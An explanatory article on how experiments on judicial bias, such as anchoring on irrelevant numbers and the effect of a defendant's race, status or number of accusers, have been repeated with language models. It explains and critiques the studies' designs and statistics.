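# Judicial bias experiments repeated on language models

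## How a bias experiment on judges is repeated with a language model

Judicial bias experiments test whether details that should not matter change the decisions of judges and jurors. Psychologists and legal scholars write a short case, known as a vignette, and vary one or more details between versions, such as a number in the file or the defendant's race. Each participant usually sees only one version. If groups that saw different versions decide differently, the varied detail is the likely cause, because the rest of the case was the same. The participants may be sitting judges, practising lawyers or mock jurors, who are ordinary people acting as jurors.

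In recent years researchers have given such vignettes to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To produce text, a language model repeatedly computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, given the text so far, and the software picks one. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for testing models this way. Some researchers want to know whether a model can stand in for human participants, while others study it as a decision system and look for whatever might distort its output. The second reason matters in practice in law. Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, considered models as possible alternatives to jurors because their answers vary less than human ones. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) discusses software that would flag unusual sentences so that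 a judge can reconsider them. Both uses would be much less appealing if the model had the same biases as people, or others of its own.

### An irrelevant dollar figure

Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich published a classic human experiment, "Inside the Judicial Mind", in 2001. They tested 167 federal magistrate judges, who are judicial officers of the US federal trial courts, for five known errors of judgment. One was anchoring, in which a number people see beforehand (the anchor) pulls their numerical judgment toward it.

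The vignette described a plaintiff badly injured by the defendant's delivery truck. The defendant admitted liability, so only the amount of damages remained to be decided. Judges in the control group just set an award. Judges in the anchor group first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case. Federal courts hear this kind of lawsuit only if the amount in dispute reaches a minimum, then $75,000, and the defendant argued that the claim fell short. The injuries were plainly worth more. *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), by the same three authors, reports that all but two of the judges found the motion meritless. The $75,000 figure should then have had no effect on the award.

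The 66 judges in the control group awarded $1,249,000 on average. The 50 judges in the anchor group, who had ruled on the motion, awarded $882,000, or 29% less. The top quarter of awards began at $1,925,000 in the control group and at $1,000,000 in the anchor group.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, give the appropriateness of a damages award as an example of an outcome that is intrinsically hard to measure. The experiment avoids this difficulty by comparing two groups of judges who valued the same injury, so readers can interpret the result without knowing the correct award. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but in this experiment the response rate differed significantly between them, so the judges who answered may not have been perfectly comparable.

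The setting also differs from a courtroom. In the usual procedure of Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, described in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (2015), judges at an educational conference fill in a questionnaire that contains the test case and three to five others on different issues. The judges may withdraw their answers from the research afterwards. *Blinking on the Bench*, by the same researchers, concedes that judges take more care over real rulings than over a conference questionnaire, but says this probably doesn't explain the results.

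### The same experiment with a model

Sun and colleagues, for example, repeated a mock-jury experiment that Fraser and colleagues published in 2023. They used three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the companies have since replaced.

The models received the same material as the human jurors, an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial with juror instructions, opening and closing statements and testimony. Reusing the original wording keeps the comparison direct. A recent study was chosen partly so that the jurors and the models' training text would reflect roughly the same social attitudes. A repeat of the 2001 damages case would lack that advantage, and it would probably be safer to compare the percentage gap between the groups than the dollar amounts.

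The system prompt is an instruction that the model receives before everything else, including the case material. Here, the prompts assigned the model the role of a juror. Unlike a magistrate judge answering the questionnaire, a model has no role in the case unless the text gives it one.

Sun and colleagues varied four details in the transcript: the defendant's race (Black or White), his occupation (landscaper or dentist, as a sign of social status), the number of people accusing him (one or five), and the delay before the report (5, 20 or 35 years). They tested all 24 combinations (2 × 2 × 2 × 3). In this factorial design, each verdict counts towards the comparison for every factor, and the researchers can also check whether the effect of one factor depends on another.

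Each participant is replaced by a run, which is one independent query in which the model retains nothing from earlier queries. With 32 runs for each version, every model produced 768 responses, and the three models together produced 2,304. Runs are not equivalent to human participants, however, and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) does not treat repeated outputs on one task as independent replications.

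A model's temperature setting controls how much chance affects its choice of the next word. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most probable word, so repeated runs give similar answers. Sun and colleagues chose 1.0 for the OpenAI models, whose scale runs from 0 to 2, and 0.5 for Claude, whose scale runs from 0 to 1. Both values are in the middle of their scale, but they are not the same setting, and this complicates one of the main findings, that the models answered more consistently than human jurors. On a guilt scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers scatter around their mean) was 2.70 for Claude, 9.60 for GPT-4o and 11.84 for o1, against 22 to 32 for the human jurors. Claude's lower temperature may partly explain its very narrow spread.

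Whether a model seems harsher or more lenient than people can depend on whether researchers ask for a rating or a verdict. Each model gave both a probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and a verdict of guilty or not guilty. The models' mean probability was about 64, higher than the jurors' 58.82, but they convicted in 21% of runs, compared with 49% for the jurors. Sun and colleagues infer that the models applied a higher standard of proof.

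Before deciding on guilt, the models answered nine other questions, including how worried they were about appearing racist, and these may also have affected their verdicts. A pilot study with two of the models, run before these questions were added, gave similar overall levels (a mean of 63.30 and 26% guilty), so the questions probably had little effect, at least on the averages. Refusals are another problem. When Sun and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet two versions side by side and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty, it mostly declined to choose. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* also reports occasional refusals, especially from the later Claude Sonnet 4. If a model refuses more often in one version of a case than in another, leaving out those runs can create a difference or hide one.

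The last step compares the model's results with those of the judges in the original experiment. The comparison covers both the effect of the detail and the overall level of the answers, because a model may award less than the judges in every version and still respond to the anchor exactly as they did.

### Measuring the effect

Four measures recur in this research. The figures in the right-hand column below are invented. In the damages example, a model awards $500,000 on average when it sees an anchor of $900,000, and $300,000 when the anchor is $100,000. In the criminal example, the model decides 100 cases twice, first without a certain detail and then with it. It convicts in 40 cases without the detail and in 60 with it; 25 cases change from acquittal to conviction, and 5 change from conviction to acquittal.

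| Measure | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | mean answer in one version − mean answer in the other | $500,000 − $300,000 = $200,000 |
| Anchoring index | (mean under high anchor − mean under low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor) | $200,000 ÷ $800,000 = 0.25 |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)], where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of guilty verdicts in the two versions | (0.6 ÷ 0.4) ÷ (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 2.25 |
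| Share of decisions that flip | cases whose decision changes ÷ all cases | (25 + 5) ÷ 100 = 30% |

The mean difference is the easiest measure to understand, but it is also the one most easily distorted by a few extreme answers. *Blinking on the Bench* also describes a later experiment with a similar injury, in which some judges learned that the plaintiff had demanded $10 million in settlement talks. Their mean award was $2,210,000, compared with $808,000 in the control group, but the median (the middle award when all are put in order) rose only from $700,000 to $1 million.

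The anchoring index has no units. It is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the answers differ by as much as the anchors do. Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman proposed it in 1995, using medians instead of means. *Fooling with facts* (2019) reports that their average index was 0.49, so their participants' answers differed by about half as much as the anchors. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) adapts the index to logarithms, which measure proportional changes and suit quantities that range over several orders of magnitude. The table's index can't be calculated for the 2001 damages study, because that study compared one anchor with no anchor.

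Readers often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities. In the invented example the odds ratio is 2.25, but convictions are only 1.5 times as frequent (60% against 40%). Sun and colleagues found an odds ratio of 18.16 for five accusers against one, and they describe defendants with five accusers as "18.16 times more likely" to be found guilty, which is wording for a ratio of probabilities. Together, the odds ratio and the overall conviction rate of 21% imply that roughly 3% of defendants with one accuser and 39% of those with five were found guilty. Conviction was therefore about eleven or twelve times as likely with five accusers, which is still a very large effect.

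The share of flips includes verdict changes that cancel out in an average. In the invented example, the conviction rate rises by 20 percentage points, but 30% of the cases change because some go from conviction to acquittal. A human experiment in which each participant sees only one version cannot be used to measure this share. Measuring it with a model requires a control, because two runs on identical text can end in different verdicts at any temperature above zero. Only flips beyond that background rate count as an effect of the detail.

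### What can come out

A model may show the human bias at about the same strength, or much more weakly or strongly. It may show the opposite bias, for instance by awarding more after a low anchor, or the detail may have no measurable effect. A model may also respond to a detail that left people largely unmoved, which a search for human biases can miss. In the trial by Fraser and colleagues, the reporting delay had no robust effect on the human jurors, but the models convicted more readily after a delay of five years than after 35, with an odds ratio of 1.60.

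A language model can match the size of the human anchoring effect without behaving as people do. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on two kinds of estimate. On general-knowledge questions, its median anchoring index was exactly 0, meaning it typically gave the answer it had learned, whatever the anchor. On questions about invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, meaning its estimates roughly matched the anchor. People tend to fall in between because they rely partly on an anchor even when they know something about the subject. An equal mix of the two kinds of question would give the model an average index close to 0.5, which could be mistaken for human behaviour. Damages and prison terms resemble the invented quantities in that there is no single correct figure for a model to recall.

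Findings of no effect need the same care. In Sun and colleagues' regression on verdicts, some of the estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet have standard errors above 2,000, which usually means that a condition contained no guilty verdicts. When a model almost never convicts, a manipulated detail has little room to change its verdicts. The lack of a significant difference between models on this measure is therefore weak evidence that they respond alike.

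### Why "bias" needs a legal standard

An experiment of this kind shows that a detail changed the decision, but whether the change is a bias depends on the law. An extralegal factor is a detail that should not affect the decision under the applicable law. The rule is clear for some details. For example, the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct, which Rachlinski and colleagues cite, forbids judges to show bias on grounds that include race, sex and socioeconomic status.

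A plaintiff's settlement demand carries information about what the claim is worth, as Rachlinski and colleagues acknowledge, but the rules of evidence bar judges from using it at trial. A judge who follows it commits a legal error even if the resulting estimate is sensible. The $75,000 in the 2001 experiment may also have been informative, as the authors note, because the motion could have conveyed the defendant's honest belief that the case was worth very little. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* addresses this by presenting identical numbers either as the output of a random generator or as information from a reliable source. Moving towards the number is reasonable when the source is reliable but hard to defend when the number is random.

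Several people who independently report similar conduct can make one another more credible, and a juror who disregarded this would be ignoring evidence. Yet Sun and colleagues note that most legal systems restrict evidence of a defendant's other offences because it may prejudice the jury. The odds ratio of 18.16 for five accusers therefore measures a bias only where the law excludes such evidence or limits its use to some other purpose.

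Whether remorse should affect a decision depends on the stage of the case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list expressions of remorse among the case-specific information that a human judge may take into account, and they class demeanour and fatigue as noise. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) gives simulated jurors emotional statements by defendants with varying backgrounds. In many courts an apology may properly shorten a sentence, but there is no comparable reason for it to make conviction less likely. A model that responded to an apology equally at both stages would therefore depart from the law when deciding guilt.

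## Numbers that pull a sentence up or down

Dice are a good source of anchors for sentencing experiments because nobody can defend a longer prison sentence after a higher throw as a sensible use of evidence. The psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack used dice in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), a series of four studies with legal professionals. Twenty years later, another group adapted the dice study for an AI model.

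### Throwing dice for the prosecutor

In the procedure described in *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), participants read the file of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. Legal experts had helped to prepare the file. Participants then learned the prosecutor's demand, which was three months on probation for one group and nine months for the other. They said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and then set a sentence themselves in the role of judge.

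In one study the participants were practising judges and prosecutors at an educational conference, with an average of 13 years in the profession. They read in their instructions that the sentencing demand was a random number and reflected no legal expertise. Those who saw the higher number still imposed longer sentences.

Some participants in the earlier study may not have believed the instructions, so participants in the next study threw dice and wrote the total on their own questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the total was always three or nine. These participants were junior lawyers with some courtroom experience of criminal cases, not sitting judges. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports mean sentences of 5.28 months after a three and 7.81 months after a nine.

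Lawyers who threw a nine imposed sentences almost 50% longer than those who threw a three. The anchors were six months apart and the mean sentences 2.53 months apart, so the anchoring index is 2.53 ÷ 6, or about 0.42. Yet 79% of the participants said the demand was irrelevant to their decision. Both studies compared a high demand with a low one, but neither included a group that saw no demand, so they cannot show whether the low number shortened sentences, the high number lengthened them, or both.

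Englich discusses the objection that real prosecutors do not throw dice. She and her colleagues then used a rape case and more realistic sources for the number. In one experiment, a journalist asked judges whether the sentence would be higher or lower than either one year or three years. In another, a courtroom spectator shouted for either five years in jail or the defendant's release. Sentences again moved towards the number. The effect was as strong in experienced judges as in junior lawyers, although the judges felt more certain of their decisions.

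### Which numbers have an effect

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate experiments, covering 29 studies with 93 effect sizes and 8,549 participants. It reports the effect as *d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. In studies with a control group, *d* averaged 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.73. In studies without one, it averaged 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12). The larger average is to be expected, because those studies compare a high anchor with a low one, and the two push answers in opposite directions. Both averages may be too high, because the meta-analysis found some evidence of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results.

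Most of this research concerns civil damages. Awards have moved toward the plaintiff's claim, a figure from an expert witness, a figure in inadmissible evidence and, as in the 2001 experiment, an amount in a meritless motion. Rachlinski and colleagues found less obvious examples in 2015 experiments with more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges gave higher compensation when they learned of a legal cap on damages, although a cap can lawfully only reduce an award. A plaintiff's remark about an award on a television court show also influenced them. Judges who set sentences in months gave shorter ones than judges who set them in years.

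In some experiments, absurdly high claims damaged the plaintiff's credibility and lowered the award, but in others they still raised it.

Bystranowski and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that the strength of a legal anchor depends on the relevance of the number and the expertise of the decision-maker. An effect of expertise would be hard to reconcile with the German studies, in which experience made no difference.

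*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger meta-analysis not limited to law, combined 2,601 effect sizes and found an average of 0.825 on a scale very similar to *d*. The effect was smaller or absent when the number was random, when people saw it without being asked to compare it with anything, and when it measured something other than the quantity in question. The dice study found a large effect with random numbers, but randomness was the only one of these three conditions that should have weakened its effect. The lawyers received the number as a demand in months, the same unit as their sentence, and had to compare it with the sentence they thought right.

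### When the number carries information

In an ordinary trial, the prosecutor is a trained lawyer who has read the file and probably knows what sentences courts have imposed in similar cases. A judge who moves towards the sentence the prosecutor demands may therefore be making reasonable use of a colleague's opinion.

Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, gave 475 German law students a manslaughter file with closing arguments from both sides. The prosecution demanded 105 or 153 months and the defence 27 or 75. The students set a sentence without first having to compare it with the demands, which is closer to a real trial. As a group, they followed both sides' demands, and it made no difference which side spoke first. The pattern of individual answers suggested that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence. These results don't show that the students made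 an error, because the demands were plausible and came from lawyers in the case.

Records of real trials have the same weakness. Englich cites analyses of court files in which judges gave great weight to the prosecution's request. But prosecutors ask for more in graver cases, which judges would punish more severely anyway, so the files alone cannot show how much the requested number itself affected the sentence.

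Experiments can separate the effect of a number from the expertise of the person proposing it. In a 2001 study by Englich and Mussweiler, a first-year computer science student took the role of the prosecutor, and experienced trial judges still moved strongly towards the sentence the student proposed. Choosing the number with dice removes whatever authority the student may have had. In people, a demand has influence even when it carries no information, though information can add to that influence.

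### Why an irrelevant number might matter

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described anchoring in 1974, explained it as insufficient adjustment. In their account, people start from the anchor and move away from it only until they reach the near edge of the range of acceptable answers, so they end up too close to the anchor. Englich objects that this explanation works poorly for plausible anchors. Three and nine months are both believable sentences for a twelfth theft, so a lawyer who started from either would have no reason to adjust.

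The account also implies that people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor, since they have less time to move away from it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four studies with 898 participants and could not confirm it. They propose discarding the current version of the model but still expect some theory of adjustment to succeed.

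A rival explanation, selective accessibility, is that the anchor changes what people think about. A lawyer who considers whether nine months is right looks for facts that would justify nine months, such as the eleven earlier thefts. Even if the lawyer rejects nine months as too high, those facts remain easy to recall when setting the sentence. The last study in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* supports this, because incriminating arguments came to mind more readily after a high demand than after a low one. The evidence for the theory as a whole is mixed. Röseler and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Harris and colleagues that reports failures to replicate one of the theory's key results.

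Under the scale distortion theory that Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012, a sentencing demand changes the number people choose but not their view of the case. Six months looks mild after a demand for nine months and severe after a demand for three, so two lawyers who hear different demands will write down different numbers even if they agree that the thief deserves a moderately severe sentence. An older model of punitive damages, by Kahneman and colleagues, rests on the similar idea that jurors largely agree on how outrageous the conduct was and how severely to punish it, but differ widely when they convert this into dollars.

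The theories differ on whether an anchor should also change judgments that involve no number, and research on damages claims supports both sides. In a 1996 experiment by Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein, a higher claim raised the award but did not change how severe the injury seemed, which fits scale distortion. Englich cites the same experiment as also finding that a higher claim made the defendant seem more likely to have caused the injury. That fits selective accessibility, although jurors may have inferred that a plaintiff who asks for more has a stronger case. Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours neither theory and that each may explain some cases.

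In two of the studies by Röseler and colleagues, anchoring disappeared when participants answered on a visual scale or chose between two options. The answer format can therefore determine whether an experiment finds anchoring, which matters when testing a model.

### The dice study on an AI model

In autumn 2026, Imperatrice and colleagues adapted the dice study for Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI. Jev receives a description of a situation and a set of possible answers. It returns a probability for each answer, rather than text as a chatbot would, so that other software can use the result directly.

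The researchers gave Jev a shoplifting case preceded by one line giving the sum of two tossed dice. The sum varied from 2 to 12, and Jev rated the appropriate sentence on an ordered scale from 3 to 9 months. Jev gave 500 responses for each of the 11 sums, or 5,500 in total.

The mean sentence was 6.248 months after a sum of 3 and 6.550 months after a sum of 9. The difference of 0.302 months, or about nine days, has a confidence interval from 0.287 to 0.318, so chance variation between responses is very unlikely to explain it. The anchoring index is 0.302 ÷ 6, or about 0.05.

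| | Junior lawyers, 2006 | Jev, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the number was | The prosecutor's demand, in months | The sum of two dice, with no unit |
| Question comparing the sentence with the number | Yes | No |
| Form of the answer | One sentence per person, from 1 to 12 months | Probabilities on a scale from 3 to 9 months, averaged |
| Mean after a 3 | 5.28 months | 6.248 months |
| Mean after a 9 | 7.81 months | 6.550 months |
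| Anchoring index | 0.42 | 0.05 |

On these figures, the lawyers' sentences moved about eight times as far as Jev's, but the experiments differ too much for this ratio to measure how much more prone to anchoring people are.

The most important difference is probably the role of the number. For Jev, the dice had nothing to do with the prosecutor, and Jev wasn't asked to compare the number with the sentence. The number was random, incidental and not in months, and *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* links all three features to weak or absent anchoring in people. Imhoff and Nickolaus also cite a 2005 experiment by Englich in which anchoring could disappear without the comparison question. Junior lawyers who read only Jev's line about the dice might also have shown a very small effect. Imperatrice and colleagues didn't test their version on people, so it lacks the right human baseline.

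The form of the answer matters too. Jev's score is a weighted mean, in which the position of each level on the scale counts in proportion to its probability:

score = 0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + …

Here p₀ is the probability of the lowest level, p₁ that of the next, and so on. The researchers then converted the score into months. If Jev moved 5% of its probability from three months to nine months, the mean would rise by 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 months, which is about the size of the whole effect. The most probable sentence could stay the same. A lawyer has to choose one sentence, and a small influence may change that choice if the lawyer is wavering between six and eight months.

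Jev also spread its probability widely. Its mean confidence, which falls as the probabilities scatter around the most likely level, never exceeded 17.6% and was 0.8% after a sum of 12. An even spread over the scale has a mean of six months, and all of Jev's reported means lie between 6.2 and 6.9. The low index may therefore reflect uncertainty rather than resistance to the number. The scale has a similar effect, because it excludes sentences below three or above nine months, some of which the lawyers imposed. TypeSafe's documentation also warns against using such scores to infer exact values between the levels of a scale.

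Jev's answers did not rise steadily with the dice. The mean fell between sums of 2 and 4 and generally rose from 5 onwards. It was 6.338 months at a sum of 2 and 6.811 at 12. The index therefore depends on which sums are compared. It is 0.03 for 2 against 9, 0.05 for 3 against 9, 0.06 for 3 against 12 and −0.09 for 2 against 3. The human study used only two anchors, so it could not have revealed such a pattern in people.

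In the experiment, an irrelevant sentence in the input changed the output of a model whose makers intend it for automated decisions, even though the facts of the case stayed the same. The result applies to one wording of one case, and it may not carry over to general-purpose chatbots, which produce their answers differently.

### How an anchor shifts a model's probabilities

*Anchors in the Machine* used the same kind of weighted mean on six small language models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. Its questions followed Tversky and Kahneman's original, non-legal experiment, in which people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The main analysis used questions about other groups of countries because the original question may have appeared in the models' training text.

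For each question, the software calculated the probability the model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, first after the low number and then after the high one. It rescaled the probabilities to add up to one and computed the mean. In most cases the high number shifted probability towards larger answers. This method can detect an anchor's influence even when the model's most probable answer does not change, and it needs no repeated sampling.

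The median shift across the six models was 7.17 percentage points. In the original experiment, the median human estimate rose by 20 points, from 25% to 45%. Dividing each shift by the 55-point gap between the anchors gives indices of about 0.13 for the models and 0.36 for humans. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from one question and the model figure from several. The models also varied widely, and Llama-2-7B sometimes moved away from the anchor. All six are much smaller and older than current commercial models, so these results provide little evidence about the size of the shift in those models.

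The study also measured how much the anchor contributed to the probability of each answer. It divided the prompt into four parts and calculated the probabilities with all 16 combinations of parts present or absent. The anchor's contribution is the average change in an answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to the other parts. GPT-Neo-125M often gave higher estimates after the high number even though the anchor's average contribution fell. This can happen because the average covers all 101 answers, while the estimate depends on which answers gain probability and which lose it.

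Neither measurement explains how a model computes the shift. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) found that connections between a model's components accounted for anchoring better than single components did. These connections also differed between families of models, and between models with and without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Anchoring would therefore probably be hard to remove by switching off one component, and a correction that works for one model may fail for another.

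### Asking a model to ignore the number

A simpler remedy is to tell the model to disregard the anchor. Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun tried this with GPT-4 and GPT-4o in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), using anchors that the prompt presented as expert opinions. They also tried prompts for step-by-step reasoning, reasoning from principles and reflection. None of the four methods effectively reduced the bias. They recommend giving the model hints from many angles instead, so that no single hint dominates.

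The result is now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI has long since replaced both models. The anchors are also more like a prosecutor's demand than a roll of dice. It is often reasonable for a model to follow an expert's opinion, but if the user has told it to disregard the expert, it fails to follow instructions when it still relies on that opinion, even if the opinion was informative.

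*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* summarises later research, which has produced more varied results. In a 2025 comparison of 11 models, Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Takenami and colleagues also found less anchoring in reasoning models, in price negotiations. AnchorBench, a 2026 test by Borjigin and colleagues, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, which matters when comparing a prosecutor's demand with a roll of dice.

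The multi-estimate study, from November 2026, tested newer models on factual questions with known numerical answers. The high and low anchors were the true value multiplied and divided by 1.5. In the random condition, the number came from an unrelated random generator, and the model had to classify the true value as higher or lower. This makes the test closer to the lawyers' experiment than Jev's was, at least in procedure.

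The random numbers, or anchors, had only small average effects on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-8B almost copied the anchor. Its estimates were typically about 2.15 times as high after the high anchor, which was 2.25 times the low one. This gave it an index of 0.946 on the study's logarithmic scale. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.039, meaning its estimates were about 3% higher after the high anchor.

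The researchers also tried a format that might weaken anchoring. The model gave five weighted estimates instead of one answer, and the researchers took the weighted mean. The index fell from 0.946 to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B, which had anchored strongly, but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120b, which had barely anchored. These comparisons were descriptive and did not confirm a general effect of the format.

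In a follow-up with the older GPT-4o mini, the answer scale also seemed to matter. On problems with irrelevant anchors, the gap between high and low conditions shrank from 3.27 to 0.87 percentage points when the model answered on a scale up to 13 instead of 100. With only four problems per condition, this is weak evidence, but it adds to the doubts about comparing Jev's scale of 3 to 9 months with sentences that lawyers chose freely.

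Good results on factual questions may not extend to sentencing. In a preliminary check, GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of the factual questions for a proper test of anchoring. A sentence for a twelfth theft has no correct figure to recall, so a random number might influence it more.

The Jev test and the multi-estimate study both leave out the prosecutor. A closer repeat of the 2006 experiment on a general-purpose model would use the full shoplifting file and present three or nine months as the prosecutor's demand. The model would answer the comparison question and then give a sentence of any length. Another version of the case would contain no demand. The prompt could attribute the demand to dice in half of the runs and to an experienced prosecutor in the other half. If the index were equally high in both halves, the number alone would be enough to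 change the sentence. If it fell to zero with the dice, the model would be treating the demand as information, which the law may well allow.

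## The defendant's name, race, gender and social status

Researchers who vary a defendant's race, gender or occupation cannot predict the direction of the effect as they can with an anchor, where a higher number should lead to a longer sentence. Mock jurors have been harsher on Black defendants in some experiments and on White defendants in others, and the results for language models are just as mixed.

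### Judges and mock jurors

In 2009 Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie published "Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?" with Sheri Lynn Johnson. The 133 trial judges in the study took the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair racial categories with pleasant and unpleasant words. Most of the White judges paired White with pleasant words more quickly.

The judges also decided three short cases. Two did not mention race, but some judges first saw words associated with Black Americans flash on a screen, too briefly to read consciously. The words had no consistent effect on the group, but judges with a stronger preference for White people on the association test tended to be harsher after seeing them. In the third case, which stated the defendant's race, White judges convicted Black and White defendants at similar rates, while Black judges convicted the Black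 defendant less often than the White defendant. The researchers concluded that judges have the same implicit biases as other people but can compensate for them when motivated to. The effect of race may therefore depend on whether the case makes race obvious.

Sun and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Fraser and colleagues in which mock jurors read a sexual assault trial. The jurors gave White defendants higher guilt ratings than Black defendants and convicted them more often. The defendant's occupation had no robust effect.

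Fraser and colleagues offered three possible explanations. Jurors may think of sexual assault as a crime more typical of White men. They may also overcorrect because they don't want to seem racist, which psychologists discuss as aversive racism. Or they may judge a member of their own group more severely for bringing it into disrepute, which is known as the black sheep effect. Most of the jurors were White, so all three explanations predict the same result.

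### Three models as jurors

In the separate runs that Sun and colleagues collected, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also harsher on White defendants, with an odds ratio for conviction of 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 1.93). Given the overall conviction rate of 21%, this implies that the models convicted about 24.8% of White defendants and 17.2% of Black defendants. White defendants were therefore about 1.4 times as likely to be convicted. The paper's phrase "1.58 times more likely" treats the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities.

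The models also convicted the dentist slightly more often than the landscaper, by about 3.7 percentage points (odds ratio 1.25, 1.02 to 1.53). The human jurors showed no robust effect of status, and earlier research on jurors mostly found a disadvantage for defendants of low status. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this bias from news stories about crimes by prominent people or from hostility towards elites in online text, but they did not test either idea.

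Race changed the conviction rate by about 7.5 percentage points and occupation by about 3.7, while going from one accuser to five raised it by about 35.

GPT-4o and o1 gave White defendants higher guilt ratings, but Claude, whose ratings barely varied, did not. Sun and colleagues had expected o1 to be the least biased because it reasons at length before answering, but found no sign that it was.

Some of the test statistics in the paper can't be right. Race and the number of accusers have the same chi-square value, 496.27. Race and reporting delay have the same *F* value (a statistic for comparing group means), 20.00, with degrees of freedom that fit a factor with three levels, although race had only two. The odds ratio for race is probably sound, because it follows from a separate coefficient in the regression table (e^0.457 ≈ 1.58) whose standard error and test value agree. The claim that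 the models differed in their response to race has weaker support, because its test statistic is also identical to the one for delay.

### Two versions side by side

The results changed when Sun and colleagues gave each model two transcripts at once, identical except for one detail, and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty.

| Detail | Mock jurors | Models, one version per run | Models, two versions together |
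|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Harsher on White defendants | Harsher on White defendants (odds ratio 1.58) | GPT-4o and o1: no racial bias reported |
| Occupation | No robust effect | Harsher on the dentist (1.25) | o1: landscaper guiltier in every pair; GPT-4o: even split |
| Number of accusers | Harsher with five | Harsher with five (18.16) | GPT-4o and o1: five accusers in every pair |
| Reporting delay | No robust effect | Harsher after 5 years than after 35 (1.60) | GPT-4o and o1: shorter delay in every pair |

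In separate runs, the models as a group convicted the dentist more often than the landscaper, with no significant difference between models. But when o1 compared the two directly, it always rated the landscaper as more likely to be guilty. Claude mostly refused to compare defendants, but it chose the one with five accusers in about 42% of pairs.

The 24 versions of the transcript form only 12 pairs that differ in race alone, so the proportion reported for GPT-4o, 0.083, corresponds to one pair. The paper labels these proportions "p", which readers could mistake for p-values. Sun and colleagues interpret 0.083 as no racial bias. That is correct if GPT-4o treated the defendants as equally likely to be guilty in the other 11 pairs, but if it chose the Black defendant in those pairs, the result would be a strong bias in the opposite direction. The main text doesn't report how many pairs were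 ties. The discussion also says that the models showed explicit racial bias, but the results report none for GPT-4o or o1.

If the models really showed no bias in direct comparisons, the change most likely occurred because a direct comparison makes the purpose of the test obvious. A model that sees two cases identical except for the defendant's race can easily apply the principle that race should not matter, but in a separate run it has nothing to compare the case with. Separate runs are also closer to practice, since a court normally judges one defendant at a time. A developer who tested fairness only with direct comparisons could miss a bias that affects real decisions.

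### What the models' ratings can show

Before giving its verdict, each model answered nine questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The questions covered worry about appearing racist, how typical a sex offender the defendant seemed, and personal shame at the defendant's behaviour. Sun and colleagues used these ratings to test the explanations that Fraser and colleagues had proposed for human jurors. They looked for mediators, variables through which one factor affects another. For a rating to be a mediator, race must affect it, and it must in turn affect the judgment of guilt.

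The models rated White defendants as slightly more typical sex offenders (the correlation between race and the rating was 0.074). The rating correlated much more strongly with guilt (0.662). Multiplying the two gives about 0.05, so the rating can explain only a small effect of race on guilt, even if it does influence judgments of guilt. The figures for shame are similar (0.085 and 0.566). The models also found White defendants a little less credible. Sun and colleagues conclude that all three ratings partly explain the harsher treatment of White defendants.

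The models reported more worry about appearing racist when the defendant was Black. This rating had by far the strongest correlation with race (−0.428), but its correlation with guilt was only −0.076. It was not a significant mediator on its own, but it became one when the researchers analysed all the ratings together. Overcorrection therefore remains a possible explanation, although the paper largely dismisses it.

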